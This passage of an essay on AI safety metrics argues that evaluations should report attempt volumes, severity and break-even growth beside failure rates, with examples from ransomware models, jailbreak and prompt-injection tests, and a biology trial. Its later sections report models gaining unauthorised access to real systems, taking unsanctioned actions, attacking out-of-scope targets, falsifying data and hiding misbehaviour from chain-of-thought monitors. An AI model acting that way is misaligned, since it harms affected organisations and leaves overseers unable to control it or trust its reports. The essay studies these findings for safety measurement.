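The estimate from past successes may be far too high. It relies partly on LockBit, whose roughly 190 affiliates (partners who carried out the attacks) had about 2,500 victims in four years, or about three a year each. But an affiliate can be a group. If LockBit's affiliates were ten-person groups, the same calculation would give about 35 attacks a year per group instead of 350. Two convicted LockBit affiliates each carried out at least four to six attacks a year, but criminals who get caught may be unusually active.

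The estimate from income may be too low. Murray and colleagues list nine technical steps that can fail, with most likely success probabilities between 50% and 90%. Multiplying these gives 6.4% rather than 10%, and at 6.4% a gang would need about 625 attacks to collect 12 ransoms. The result also depends on how many victims pay. At a 10% success rate, the gang would need about 520 attacks if 23% of victims pay, which is Coveware's latest detailed rate, and only 250 if 48% pay, as in Sophos's survey.

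The number of gangs is even less certain. Murray and colleagues start from 700 affiliates and multiply by their estimates of the share that work in ten-person groups, target firms of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through flaws in internet-facing software. That leaves about 10 gangs, with a range of 1 to 40. The 700 affiliates belong to eight large ransomware services, but Murray and colleagues estimate that around 80 services exist. If the other 72 had ten affiliates each, the starting number would roughly double.

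Ten gangs that each make 200 attacks a year make 2,000 in total. At the 10% and 30% rates, 60 victims pay, and ransoms of $100,000 each total $6 million. That is under 1% of the worldwide payments that Chainalysis traced in 2025, a plausible share for such a narrow scenario.

### What limits the number of attacks

Working time and income are not just two ways to estimate the same number. They imply different responses to AI.

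| | Gang limited by working time | Gang that stops at 12 ransoms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 150 attacks, 4.5 ransoms | 400 attacks, 12 ransoms |
| AI doubles technical success to 20% | 150 attacks, 9 ransoms | 200 attacks, 12 ransoms |
| AI halves the work per attack | 300 attacks, 9 ransoms | 400 attacks, 12 ransoms |

A gang that wants as many ransoms as possible will collect twice as many in either case, while one that only wants a steady income will use the AI to work less. Most criminals are probably closer to the first type, but averaging the two estimates hides the difference. A forecaster has to decide which limit applies before predicting the effect of better tools.

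### What the cybercrime models suggest

Murray and colleagues estimate that the best AI systems of late 2025 raised yearly harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest estimated increase was for the amateur invoice scam, because AI helps scammers research victims and write convincing emails. Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies.

Those falls are partly an artefact of the ranges the simulated experts gave, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. The simulated experts did sometimes argue that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but a narrower, more symmetrical range can lower the average even when the best guess stays the same. For example, a best guess of 10 with bounds of 1 and 40 has an average of 13.5 in the kind of distribution that Murray and colleagues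 use. If the bounds become 5 and 15, the average falls to 10.

No single factor drove the results in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the change. The simulated experts explained that more attacks would increase the risk of getting caught and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them. Volume may still matter, since it also includes the number of attackers. Total attacks grew most in the invoice scam and in data theft by very small criminal groups.

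The finding about attempts is also weak because it depends mostly on the simulated experts. In the one scenario that humans also assessed, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Three of the four factors are quantities, and if all three were 70% too low, estimated harm would be 97% too low. The human experts predicted much larger increases in harm, in some cases by a factor of more than ten. Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them yet.

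### Attackers' effort and the effect of safeguards

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities. Developers try to prevent such access with safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and banning users who keep making them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much such safeguards reduce yearly harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

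The paper is about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt is more than two weeks of work towards causing large-scale harm. The chance of success depends on how long the novice keeps going, so

yearly risk = attempts per year × damage per success × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the probability of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average success rate, with each length of effort weighted by how common it is.

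In this model, safeguards work by wasting attackers' time. A developer hires testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests, measures how long they take to get past the safeguards, and adds time for each account ban. If a novice needs a month of work to reach a certain chance of success and another month to get past the safeguards, he reaches that chance after two months, and some novices will give up before then.

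Here is an invented example in which safeguards double the time that everything takes.

| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success with no AI | Success with AI and safeguards | Success with AI, no safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | 70% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 months | 20% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 8 months | 10% | 4% | 8% | 20% |
| Average | | 0.6% | 1.2% | 5.0% |

With 10 attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the yearly risk is $6 million without the AI system, $12 million with the safeguarded system, and $50 million with an unprotected one. Clymer and colleagues judge a system by the risk it adds, which is $6 million for the safeguarded system and $44 million for the unprotected one.

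These estimates assume that the number of attempts is fixed and that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But a helpful AI system may also lead more people to try. If attempts rise from 10 to 20 a year because of the safeguarded system, yearly risk doubles to $24 million, and the added risk triples from $6 million to $18 million. The added risk grows faster than the number of attempts because the $6 million of risk that would exist without the system stays the same.

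Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that developers can make all of them cautious. If the AI system leads to more attempts, a cautious assumption has to exceed the number expected with the system. If attempts rise from 10 to 20, the added risk is $18 million. Assuming 20 attempts both with and without the system gives $12 million, and the developer would have to assume 30 in both cases to get $18 million.

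### When safeguards fail for everyone

The formula also treats attempts as independent, although all the attackers face the same safeguards. If someone finds a general way around those safeguards and shares it, every attacker's chance of success rises at once.

Clymer and colleagues simulate this case. Attackers start at random times, and at some point the safeguards stop working for all of them. Those partway through keep their progress and advance faster from then on. Because attempts take a long time, yearly risk climbs gradually and passes the developer's limit only after three months. A developer that repairs the safeguards or restricts access within one month would therefore stay below the limit.

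In the invented example, a safeguard failure lasting the whole year would raise yearly risk from $12 million to $50 million. A 5% chance of such a failure raises average risk only to about $14 million, because most years are unaffected. That average is correct, but it is a poor guide to the bad year that the developer needs to prepare for.

The three-month delay comes from the example's settings, and Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that a failure of the safeguards doesn't change the rate of attempts, but news of the failure might attract people who had been deterred. If attempts tripled, the yearly risk in the invented example would eventually reach $150 million. The delay would also be much shorter for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, which they leave for future work.

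### More novices and a lower success rate

Suppose experts make 100 attempts a year and succeed 10% of the time. An easier tool then brings in novices, who make another 900 attempts and succeed 3% of the time.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Novices | 900 | 3% | 27 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.7% | 37 |

The overall success rate falls by 63%, from 10% to 3.7%, but the number of successes rises from 10 to 37 because attempts increase tenfold. By the break-even formula, a 2.7-fold increase in attempts would have been enough to keep the number of successes at 10. As with the amateur burglars, the rate falls because the mix of attempts changes.

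Novices may do less damage when they succeed. If each of their successes does a tenth as much harm as an expert's, total harm rises by 27% instead of 270%. In that case, total harm would be lower than before if the novices' clumsy attacks alerted defenders to a weakness that experts also used and the experts' success rate fell below 7.3%.

How many new attackers AI brings in seems to depend on the type of crime. In the models by Murray and colleagues, AI increases the number of gangs that attack small firms but hardly changes the number that attack large ones. They found no general tendency for AI to help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

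### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers can measure how much AI helps novices succeed by giving it to only some of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and language models from three leading companies, and the rest could use only the internet.

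The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but with so few successes its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it more than 2.5-fold. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and a trial of this size would probably have been enough to detect that difference.

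Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with language models did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

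The 5.2% is a success rate per person over eight weeks, not per try, because participants could repeat each task as often as they liked. This fits Clymer and colleagues' model, where one attempt can also last for months. But the trial can't show how many people would make such an attempt. The researchers recruited the participants, paid them by the hour and gave them a fully equipped laboratory, so the number of people trying was the same in both groups by design.

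| Change in the number of people who try | Change in successes if AI multiplies the rate by 0.79 | If by 1.4 | If by 2.62 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | × 0.79 | × 1.4 | × 2.62 |
| Doubles | × 1.6 | × 2.8 | × 5.2 |
| Rises tenfold | × 7.9 | × 14 | × 26 |

Even if AI lowers the success rate to 0.79 times its previous level, successes increase once the number of people who try rises by more than 27%. One hint that AI may increase that number is that trial participants with language models were more likely to start the tasks. They also got further in 21 of 22 recorded steps. But these people had already signed up for the study. Someone at home would also have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and want to cause harm, none of which the trial tested.

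The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers), which should have made them more helpful than the public versions. But they dated from mid-2025, and 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded an image for advice. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

### Are attempt counts just guesses?

An obvious objection to all these models, which Murray and colleagues largely concede, is that nobody knows how many attempts there are. They note that attackers publish little and usually mention only their successes, while victims can report only the attacks they notice and often don't disclose those. Their nine human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities.

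Differing definitions of an attack add to the problem. Murray and colleagues cite a count of 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022, which would be more than 160,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 people they think carry out such attacks. That figure probably includes every phishing email or automated scan, whereas Murray and colleagues count an attack only when a gang tries to exploit a flaw in a particular device.

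They respond by giving ranges, having an expert review each model, and publishing the individual estimates so that critics can say which ones they reject. The ranges also show that the number of attempts isn't the only weak estimate.

| | Low | Most likely | High | High divided by low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 | 7 |
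| Share of attacks that lead to a ransom | – | 1.9% | – | about 16 |

Murray and colleagues give a range for each step of an attack but not for the share in the last row. The 1.9% is the product of their most likely values, and the 16 comes from combining the steps' ranges on a logarithmic scale, assuming errors in different steps are independent. The success rate is therefore less certain than the number of attacks per gang. This makes sense because unseen failures distort success rates as much as attempt counts, which is a reason to distrust both.

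For harm that has already happened, these errors cancel when the success rate is multiplied by the number of attempts, as with the unreported burglary attempts, but only if both numbers come from the same data. Murray and colleagues combine their 10% success rate with 200 attacks a year per gang, which implies 20 break-ins instead of the roughly 35 they started from.

Estimates of relative change are also more reliable than estimates of totals. If AI increases the number of attempts by half and the success rate by a fifth, successes rise by 80% whatever the starting numbers were. Murray and colleagues recommend using their results mainly for this kind of comparison. But the increases are still guesses about what criminals will do, and better records of past attacks would only partly improve those guesses.

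A developer that reports only how much its safeguards lower the success rate, and concludes that harm will fall by the same percentage, is implicitly assuming that the number of attempts will stay the same. Clymer and colleagues make the same assumption but state it, so a reader who expects attempts to double can redo the calculation.

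## What AI safety evaluations should report beside a rate

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Recent cards contain many refusal rates and attack success rates, and some add sample sizes, confidence intervals and success rates after repeated tries. To estimate harm in real use, readers also need to know how many attempts people make, what kinds they are and how much damage a successful one does.

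### What system cards report

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mostly compares the model with earlier ones in words rather than numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5. When acting as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

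Other reports give numbers for an old and a new model, which is enough to calculate break-even growth.

| | Failure rate, older model | Failure rate, newer model | Growth in attempts that cancels the improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.5, malicious coding requests | 33.4% | 15.7% | 113% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.5, malicious computer tasks | 41.1% | 17.4% | 136% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, cyberattack jailbreaks | 41% | 8.5% | 382% |
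| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, severe misbehaviour in simulated tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | 115% |

The first two rows use refusal rates from Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). The third uses refusal rates that OpenAI published while preparing to release Astra. A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's refusals. The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

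A 113% rise in malicious coding requests would cancel Haiku's improvement, and a rise that large is plausible for a cheap model that Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

The calculation assumes that Astra improves on earlier models as much for real requests as it did for the test requests, which may be too optimistic. OpenAI says it made its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to score worse. Attackers who adapt to Astra may narrow the gap between it and the earlier models.

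### One try and many tries

Several developers now publish success rates for prompt injection when the attacker gets more than one try. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

| | One try | Several tries | Several tries, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
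| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the figures for the last two models from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column shows the result of applying the formula for independent tries to the one-try rate.

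The formula predicts too many successes every time, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The error is small for 10 or 15 tries and large for 100 or more. Readers therefore can't work out the success rates for more tries from the one-try rate alone, so the developer has to measure them.

The Opus 4.6 figures are for a system without safeguards that operates a graphical screen. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 tries was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 tries failed.

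Even two rates for the same number of tries may not be comparable. OpenAI reports that attackers succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time within 15 tries on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Schneier on Security gives 20.0% for Sol within 15 tries. The two tests probably used different sets of attacks, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable.

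### Counts without a denominator

Some reports give a count without a rate. The main finding of Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* is that, in each of three incidents, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Three break-ins are serious however many tests the company ran. But predicting how many would happen in a given number of future tests requires a rate, and three in 1,000 runs is a thousand times the rate of three in a million.

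Developers also publish how many accounts they have banned for misuse. A company that bans 10,000 accounts may have caught nearly everyone who misused its model or only a small fraction of them. A rise in bans, like a rise in recorded assaults, may only reflect better detection.

### Units and sample sizes

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 8.2% of runs, and there were about 16 of them per 100 runs. If each run had contained 200 actions, 0.08% of all actions would have been unsanctioned. A company that wanted to look safe could choose to report the last figure, although all three describe the same behaviour.

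The 95% interval for the share of runs is about 4.5% to 14.4%. If a later model misbehaved in 5 of 122 runs, the rate would be half as high, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The same interval formula doesn't work for the 19 actions, because several happened in the same run and weren't independent.

It is tempting to multiply the 8.2% by the number of runs in real use. For a million runs, that would predict unsanctioned actions in 82,000 of them. But AISI ran the test with safeguards switched off, and real tasks may rarely put an agent in a similar situation. Suppose that one real run in 1,000 resembles the test and that safeguards stop 90% of the misbehaviour. Then the estimate is

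1,000,000 × 0.001 × 8.2% × 0.1 = about 8 runs

Both added factors are invented, and together they change the answer by a factor of 10,000.

Small changes to a test can matter almost as much. In another AISI test, which OpenAI describes, Astra worked on simulated cybersecurity problems and sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. This happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether Astra could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled out internet use. Estimating the rate in real use would require knowing how clearly users set such limits.

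Evaluations should report a confidence interval even when no attack succeeds. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 2.3%.

Intervals don't cover every source of doubt. The research group Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too large to be chance. But at maximum reasoning effort, Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its written reasoning in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about how the model behaves otherwise. Running the same test more times wouldn't resolve that doubt.

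### Failure rate, prevalence and severity

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests that a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

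Yu and colleagues propose multiplying three terms:

expected harm = benchmark failure rate × prevalence × severity

Prevalence covers how often the tested situation comes up in real use and how often a failure there leads to harm. With these two frequencies and the number of requests, an evaluator can apply the formula for total harm to a benchmark result.

Prevalence alone can change which failures look most important. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused 80.6% of test requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those about violence or extremism. In WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5.9% of requests were sexual and 0.8% concerned violence or extremism. Multiplying the failure rates by these shares gives 1.15% of all requests for sexual content and 0.12% for violence, a tenfold difference between categories with similar refusal rates. (A table in the main text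 swaps the two refusal rates and the two results, but the appendix has them right.)

These estimates assume that real requests in each category are as hard to refuse as the test requests. If most real requests are milder or more obvious, the estimates are wrong even if the prevalence is right.

The paper's fuller example estimates what copyright violations would cost a platform with 1,000 daily users who each make ten requests a day.

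| | Estimate | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests a year | 3.65 million | 3.65 million requests |
| Share that are jailbreak attempts | 1% | 36,500 attempts |
| Failure rate | 0.6% | 219 failures |
| Share of failures that lead to legal action | 0.2% | 0.44 cases |
| Damages per case | $31,591 | about $14,000 |

Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power or half-power of ten, which gives $10,000 a year. The 0.6% is an old GPT-4 Turbo score on the HarmBench benchmark, so the result is only of historical interest.

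They call it an order-of-magnitude illustration, but the error may be larger than that. The 1% covers jailbreak attempts of every kind, because they had no reliable figure for those about copyright. If only one in 20 concerns copyright, the cost falls to about $700. The damages figure, however, makes the estimate too low. It is an average of the logarithms of past awards, converted back to dollars, which is close to a typical award. Expected cost depends on the ordinary mean, which is higher because of a few huge awards. If the logarithms follow a bell curve with the spread the paper reports, the mean is about $400,000, and the yearly cost would be about $180,000.

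Still, readers can find both problems because the paper shows every factor. If it had reported only a failure rate of 0.6%, they would have had no factors to correct.

### A minimum record for jailbreak tests

The first term, the failure rate, also needs more documentation than it usually gets. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on 50 harmful requests and found that the results depended heavily on who or what judged the answers. One type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a check that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that assessed how specific and convincing the answers were.

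The number of tries also mattered. One of the models, Llama 2, gave no harmful answers when the researchers made each of the 50 requests once. When they collected 100 answers to each request, the stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and the researchers' own informal check found one for 42%. A low success rate per try is compatible with both the single-try and the 100-try results. If each try had a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, a single round of 50 requests would produce none 61% of the time, but 100 independent tries at one request would produce at least one 63% of the time.

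More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistakes 1% of harmless answers for harmful ones and its errors are independent, it will report a success for 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts each, even if every answer was harmless.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose a minimum record that would let other researchers check and repeat a test:

- what counts as success, and whether a percentage refers to answers or to requests with at least one success
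- the list of test requests and how the testers selected them
- the version and settings of the model, and what the attacker could see or change
- the number of tries, the rule for stopping, and other computing costs
- a baseline in which testers make the unmodified request equally often
- the judge's version, instructions and threshold for success
- human labels to check the judge against
- the variation between repeated runs of the whole test

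The record concerns the test itself, so it doesn't include how many people attack the model in use or how much harm they do.

### The quantities to publish

Combining the two proposals with the earlier arithmetic gives nine quantities that an evaluation should publish when it reports a rate.

1. The unit and the denominator, since a rate per action, per run or per user can differ a hundredfold for the same behaviour.
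2. The sample size and a confidence interval, so that readers can tell an improvement from luck.
3. The success rate after repeated tries, for as many tries as a determined attacker could afford.
4. The current volume and the volume expected over the period in question. Where nobody can count attempts, a range like those in Murray and colleagues' models of attackers is better than nothing.
5. The mix of attempts, with a separate rate for each kind.
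6. Severity, including the worst plausible case if a single success could be a disaster.
7. The expected number of successes, because this is what victims, hospitals or support staff will have to deal with.
8. Break-even growth, which tells readers how long an improvement is likely to last.
9. The share of failures that monitoring would detect. Without it, nobody knows whether a low count of incidents means safety or poor detection.

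A model's overall failure rate depends on the mix of harmful requests it receives. Haiku 5.5 gave a harmful answer to 0.29% of harmful requests in ordinary conversation, according to Help Net Security, but failed to refuse 15.7% of malicious coding requests. If a tenth of all harmful requests were for coding, its overall failure rate would be 1.8%. If coding made up a fifth, the same model's rate would be 3.4%.

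An evaluation should also report what share of misbehaviour its monitor catches, as the comparison between Astra and Sol shows. OpenAI ran both models on the same 54,218 tasks from its own staff, and a monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the flags are independent, the reduction in the flag rate is between about 30% and 69%. But the monitor relied partly on each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals misbehaviour less often. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions and only 42% of Astra's, both models took about 81 severe actions. Those two percentages are invented, and a drop that large may be unlikely, but readers need the real ones to rule it out.

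Some developers already test their monitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, has a section that evaluates its automated monitoring of internal use.

### An invented example

A company sells an agent that manages customers' files and sometimes deletes files they wanted to keep. The company tests its current version and a new one on 20,000 tasks sampled from real use. The unit is one task, and a "success" in the formula is a task with at least one wrongful deletion.

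| | Old version, now | New version, in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test tasks with a deletion | 40 of 20,000 | 12 of 20,000 |
| Rate, with 95% interval | 0.20% (0.15 to 0.27%) | 0.06% (0.03 to 0.10%) |
| At least one deletion in 100 tasks for the same customer | 14% | 4% |
| Tasks a month | 10 million | 40 million |
| Share of tasks with administrator access | 20% | 20% |
| Average loss per task with a deletion | $500 | $500 |
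| Expected tasks with a deletion, a month | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Expected loss a month | $10 million | $12 million |
| Break-even growth in tasks | – | 233% |
| Share of these tasks that monitoring detects | 90% | 75% |
| Tasks with a detected deletion, a month | 18,000 | 18,000 |

The company could truthfully advertise a 70% fall in wrongful deletions per task. But it expects the number of tasks to grow by 300%, more than the 233% that would keep total losses level, so losses would rise by a fifth. Its incident reports would show no change, because monitoring would detect a smaller share of the losses.

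The forecast is less certain than it looks in the table. The interval for the new version's rate corresponds to about 14,000 to 42,000 tasks with deletions a month, so the total could also fall.

The mix could matter more than that. Suppose the new version deletes files in 0.2% of tasks with administrator access and 0.025% of the rest, which gives the overall rate of 0.06% in the table. If customers come to trust the agent and grant it administrator access for 40% of tasks, the overall rate rises to 0.095%. The expected number of tasks with deletions then rises from 24,000 to 38,000 a month.

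### Precedents in aviation and on online platforms

In 1997 the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal airline accidents by a factor of five within ten years, in part because it expected air traffic to grow. Its report cited a Boeing projection that an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015 unless the accident rate fell.

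By the break-even formula, flights would have to increase fivefold to cancel such an improvement. If they only doubled, accidents would fall by 60%. AI developers could set targets the same way, by estimating how much use will grow and then choosing a failure rate low enough that total harm still falls. They would find it harder to check the result, though, because much of the harm from AI misuse happens where the developer can't see it, while airlines count their flights and know about every crash.

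Online platforms have found a partial answer to that problem. Facebook and YouTube publish the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules, which they estimate by having people review a sample. YouTube's estimate for the last quarter of 2020 was 0.16 to 0.18%. The sample includes content that the platform's automated systems missed, which catch rates usually leave out.

The share of views that go to forbidden videos reflects harm better than a count of removed videos does. Two platforms may each remove 95% of forbidden videos, but if one does so within minutes and the other after a week, many more people see them on the second. The share captures this difference. It still has to be multiplied by the total number of views, since 0.17% of a billion views is 1.7 million, and that number doubles if total views double while the share stays the same.

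An AI company could have people review a random sample of conversations or agent runs in the same way, including those that no detector had flagged. For very rare failures, the sample would have to be very large. If one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, a random sample of 10,000 will contain no such conversation 90% of the time. The company would then have to rely on forecasts of rare outputs, such as those of Jones and colleagues.

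### Objections

Companies may regard their volumes as commercial secrets, and publishing the number of detected attacks could help attackers judge how good the detection is. Ukraine's Air Force also cited security when it stopped publishing missile launches. But several of the nine quantities don't reveal any volume. Break-even growth requires only two failure rates, and the change in total harm requires only the ratio of the volumes, so a company could say that its tasks had grown 2.5-fold without giving the starting number. It could show the exact numbers to outside evaluators, since companies already give them access to unreleased models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two organisations that tested the model before release.

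A stronger objection is that forecasts of volume are poor, so a forecast of total harm may be little better than a guess. How much this matters depends on the size of the improvement. If a new model cuts the failure rate by a third, total harm falls if use grows by 40% and rises if it grows by 60%, and few forecasters could reliably tell those apart a year ahead. If it cuts the failure rate by 99%, total harm falls under any reasonable forecast. Publishing the break-even growth lets readers apply their own forecasts. The company can also report the past year's volume, which requires no forecast.

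Yu and colleagues mention a related criticism, that such risk calculations may not suit AI at all because failures come from complicated interactions between people and systems. They reply that nuclear and aviation engineers face the same difficulty and still use these estimates as rough guides alongside other methods. That seems right as long as nobody treats the product as more precise than its least certain factor.

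Finally, rates are better than totals for comparing models. For example, Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers about suicide attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But the researchers estimated that ChatGPT had about 46,200 such exchanges a month and Claude about 2,300, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. After weighting by severity and by how far the answers fell short, they estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5.

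However, based on the same figures, the potential harm per exchange is about a third lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. Parents choosing a chatbot for their child should use the per-exchange figure, while a health agency deciding which company to contact first should use the total. Both figures depend on rough assumptions about how often teenagers use each chatbot or how severe each scenario is, and neither is a count of people actually harmed.
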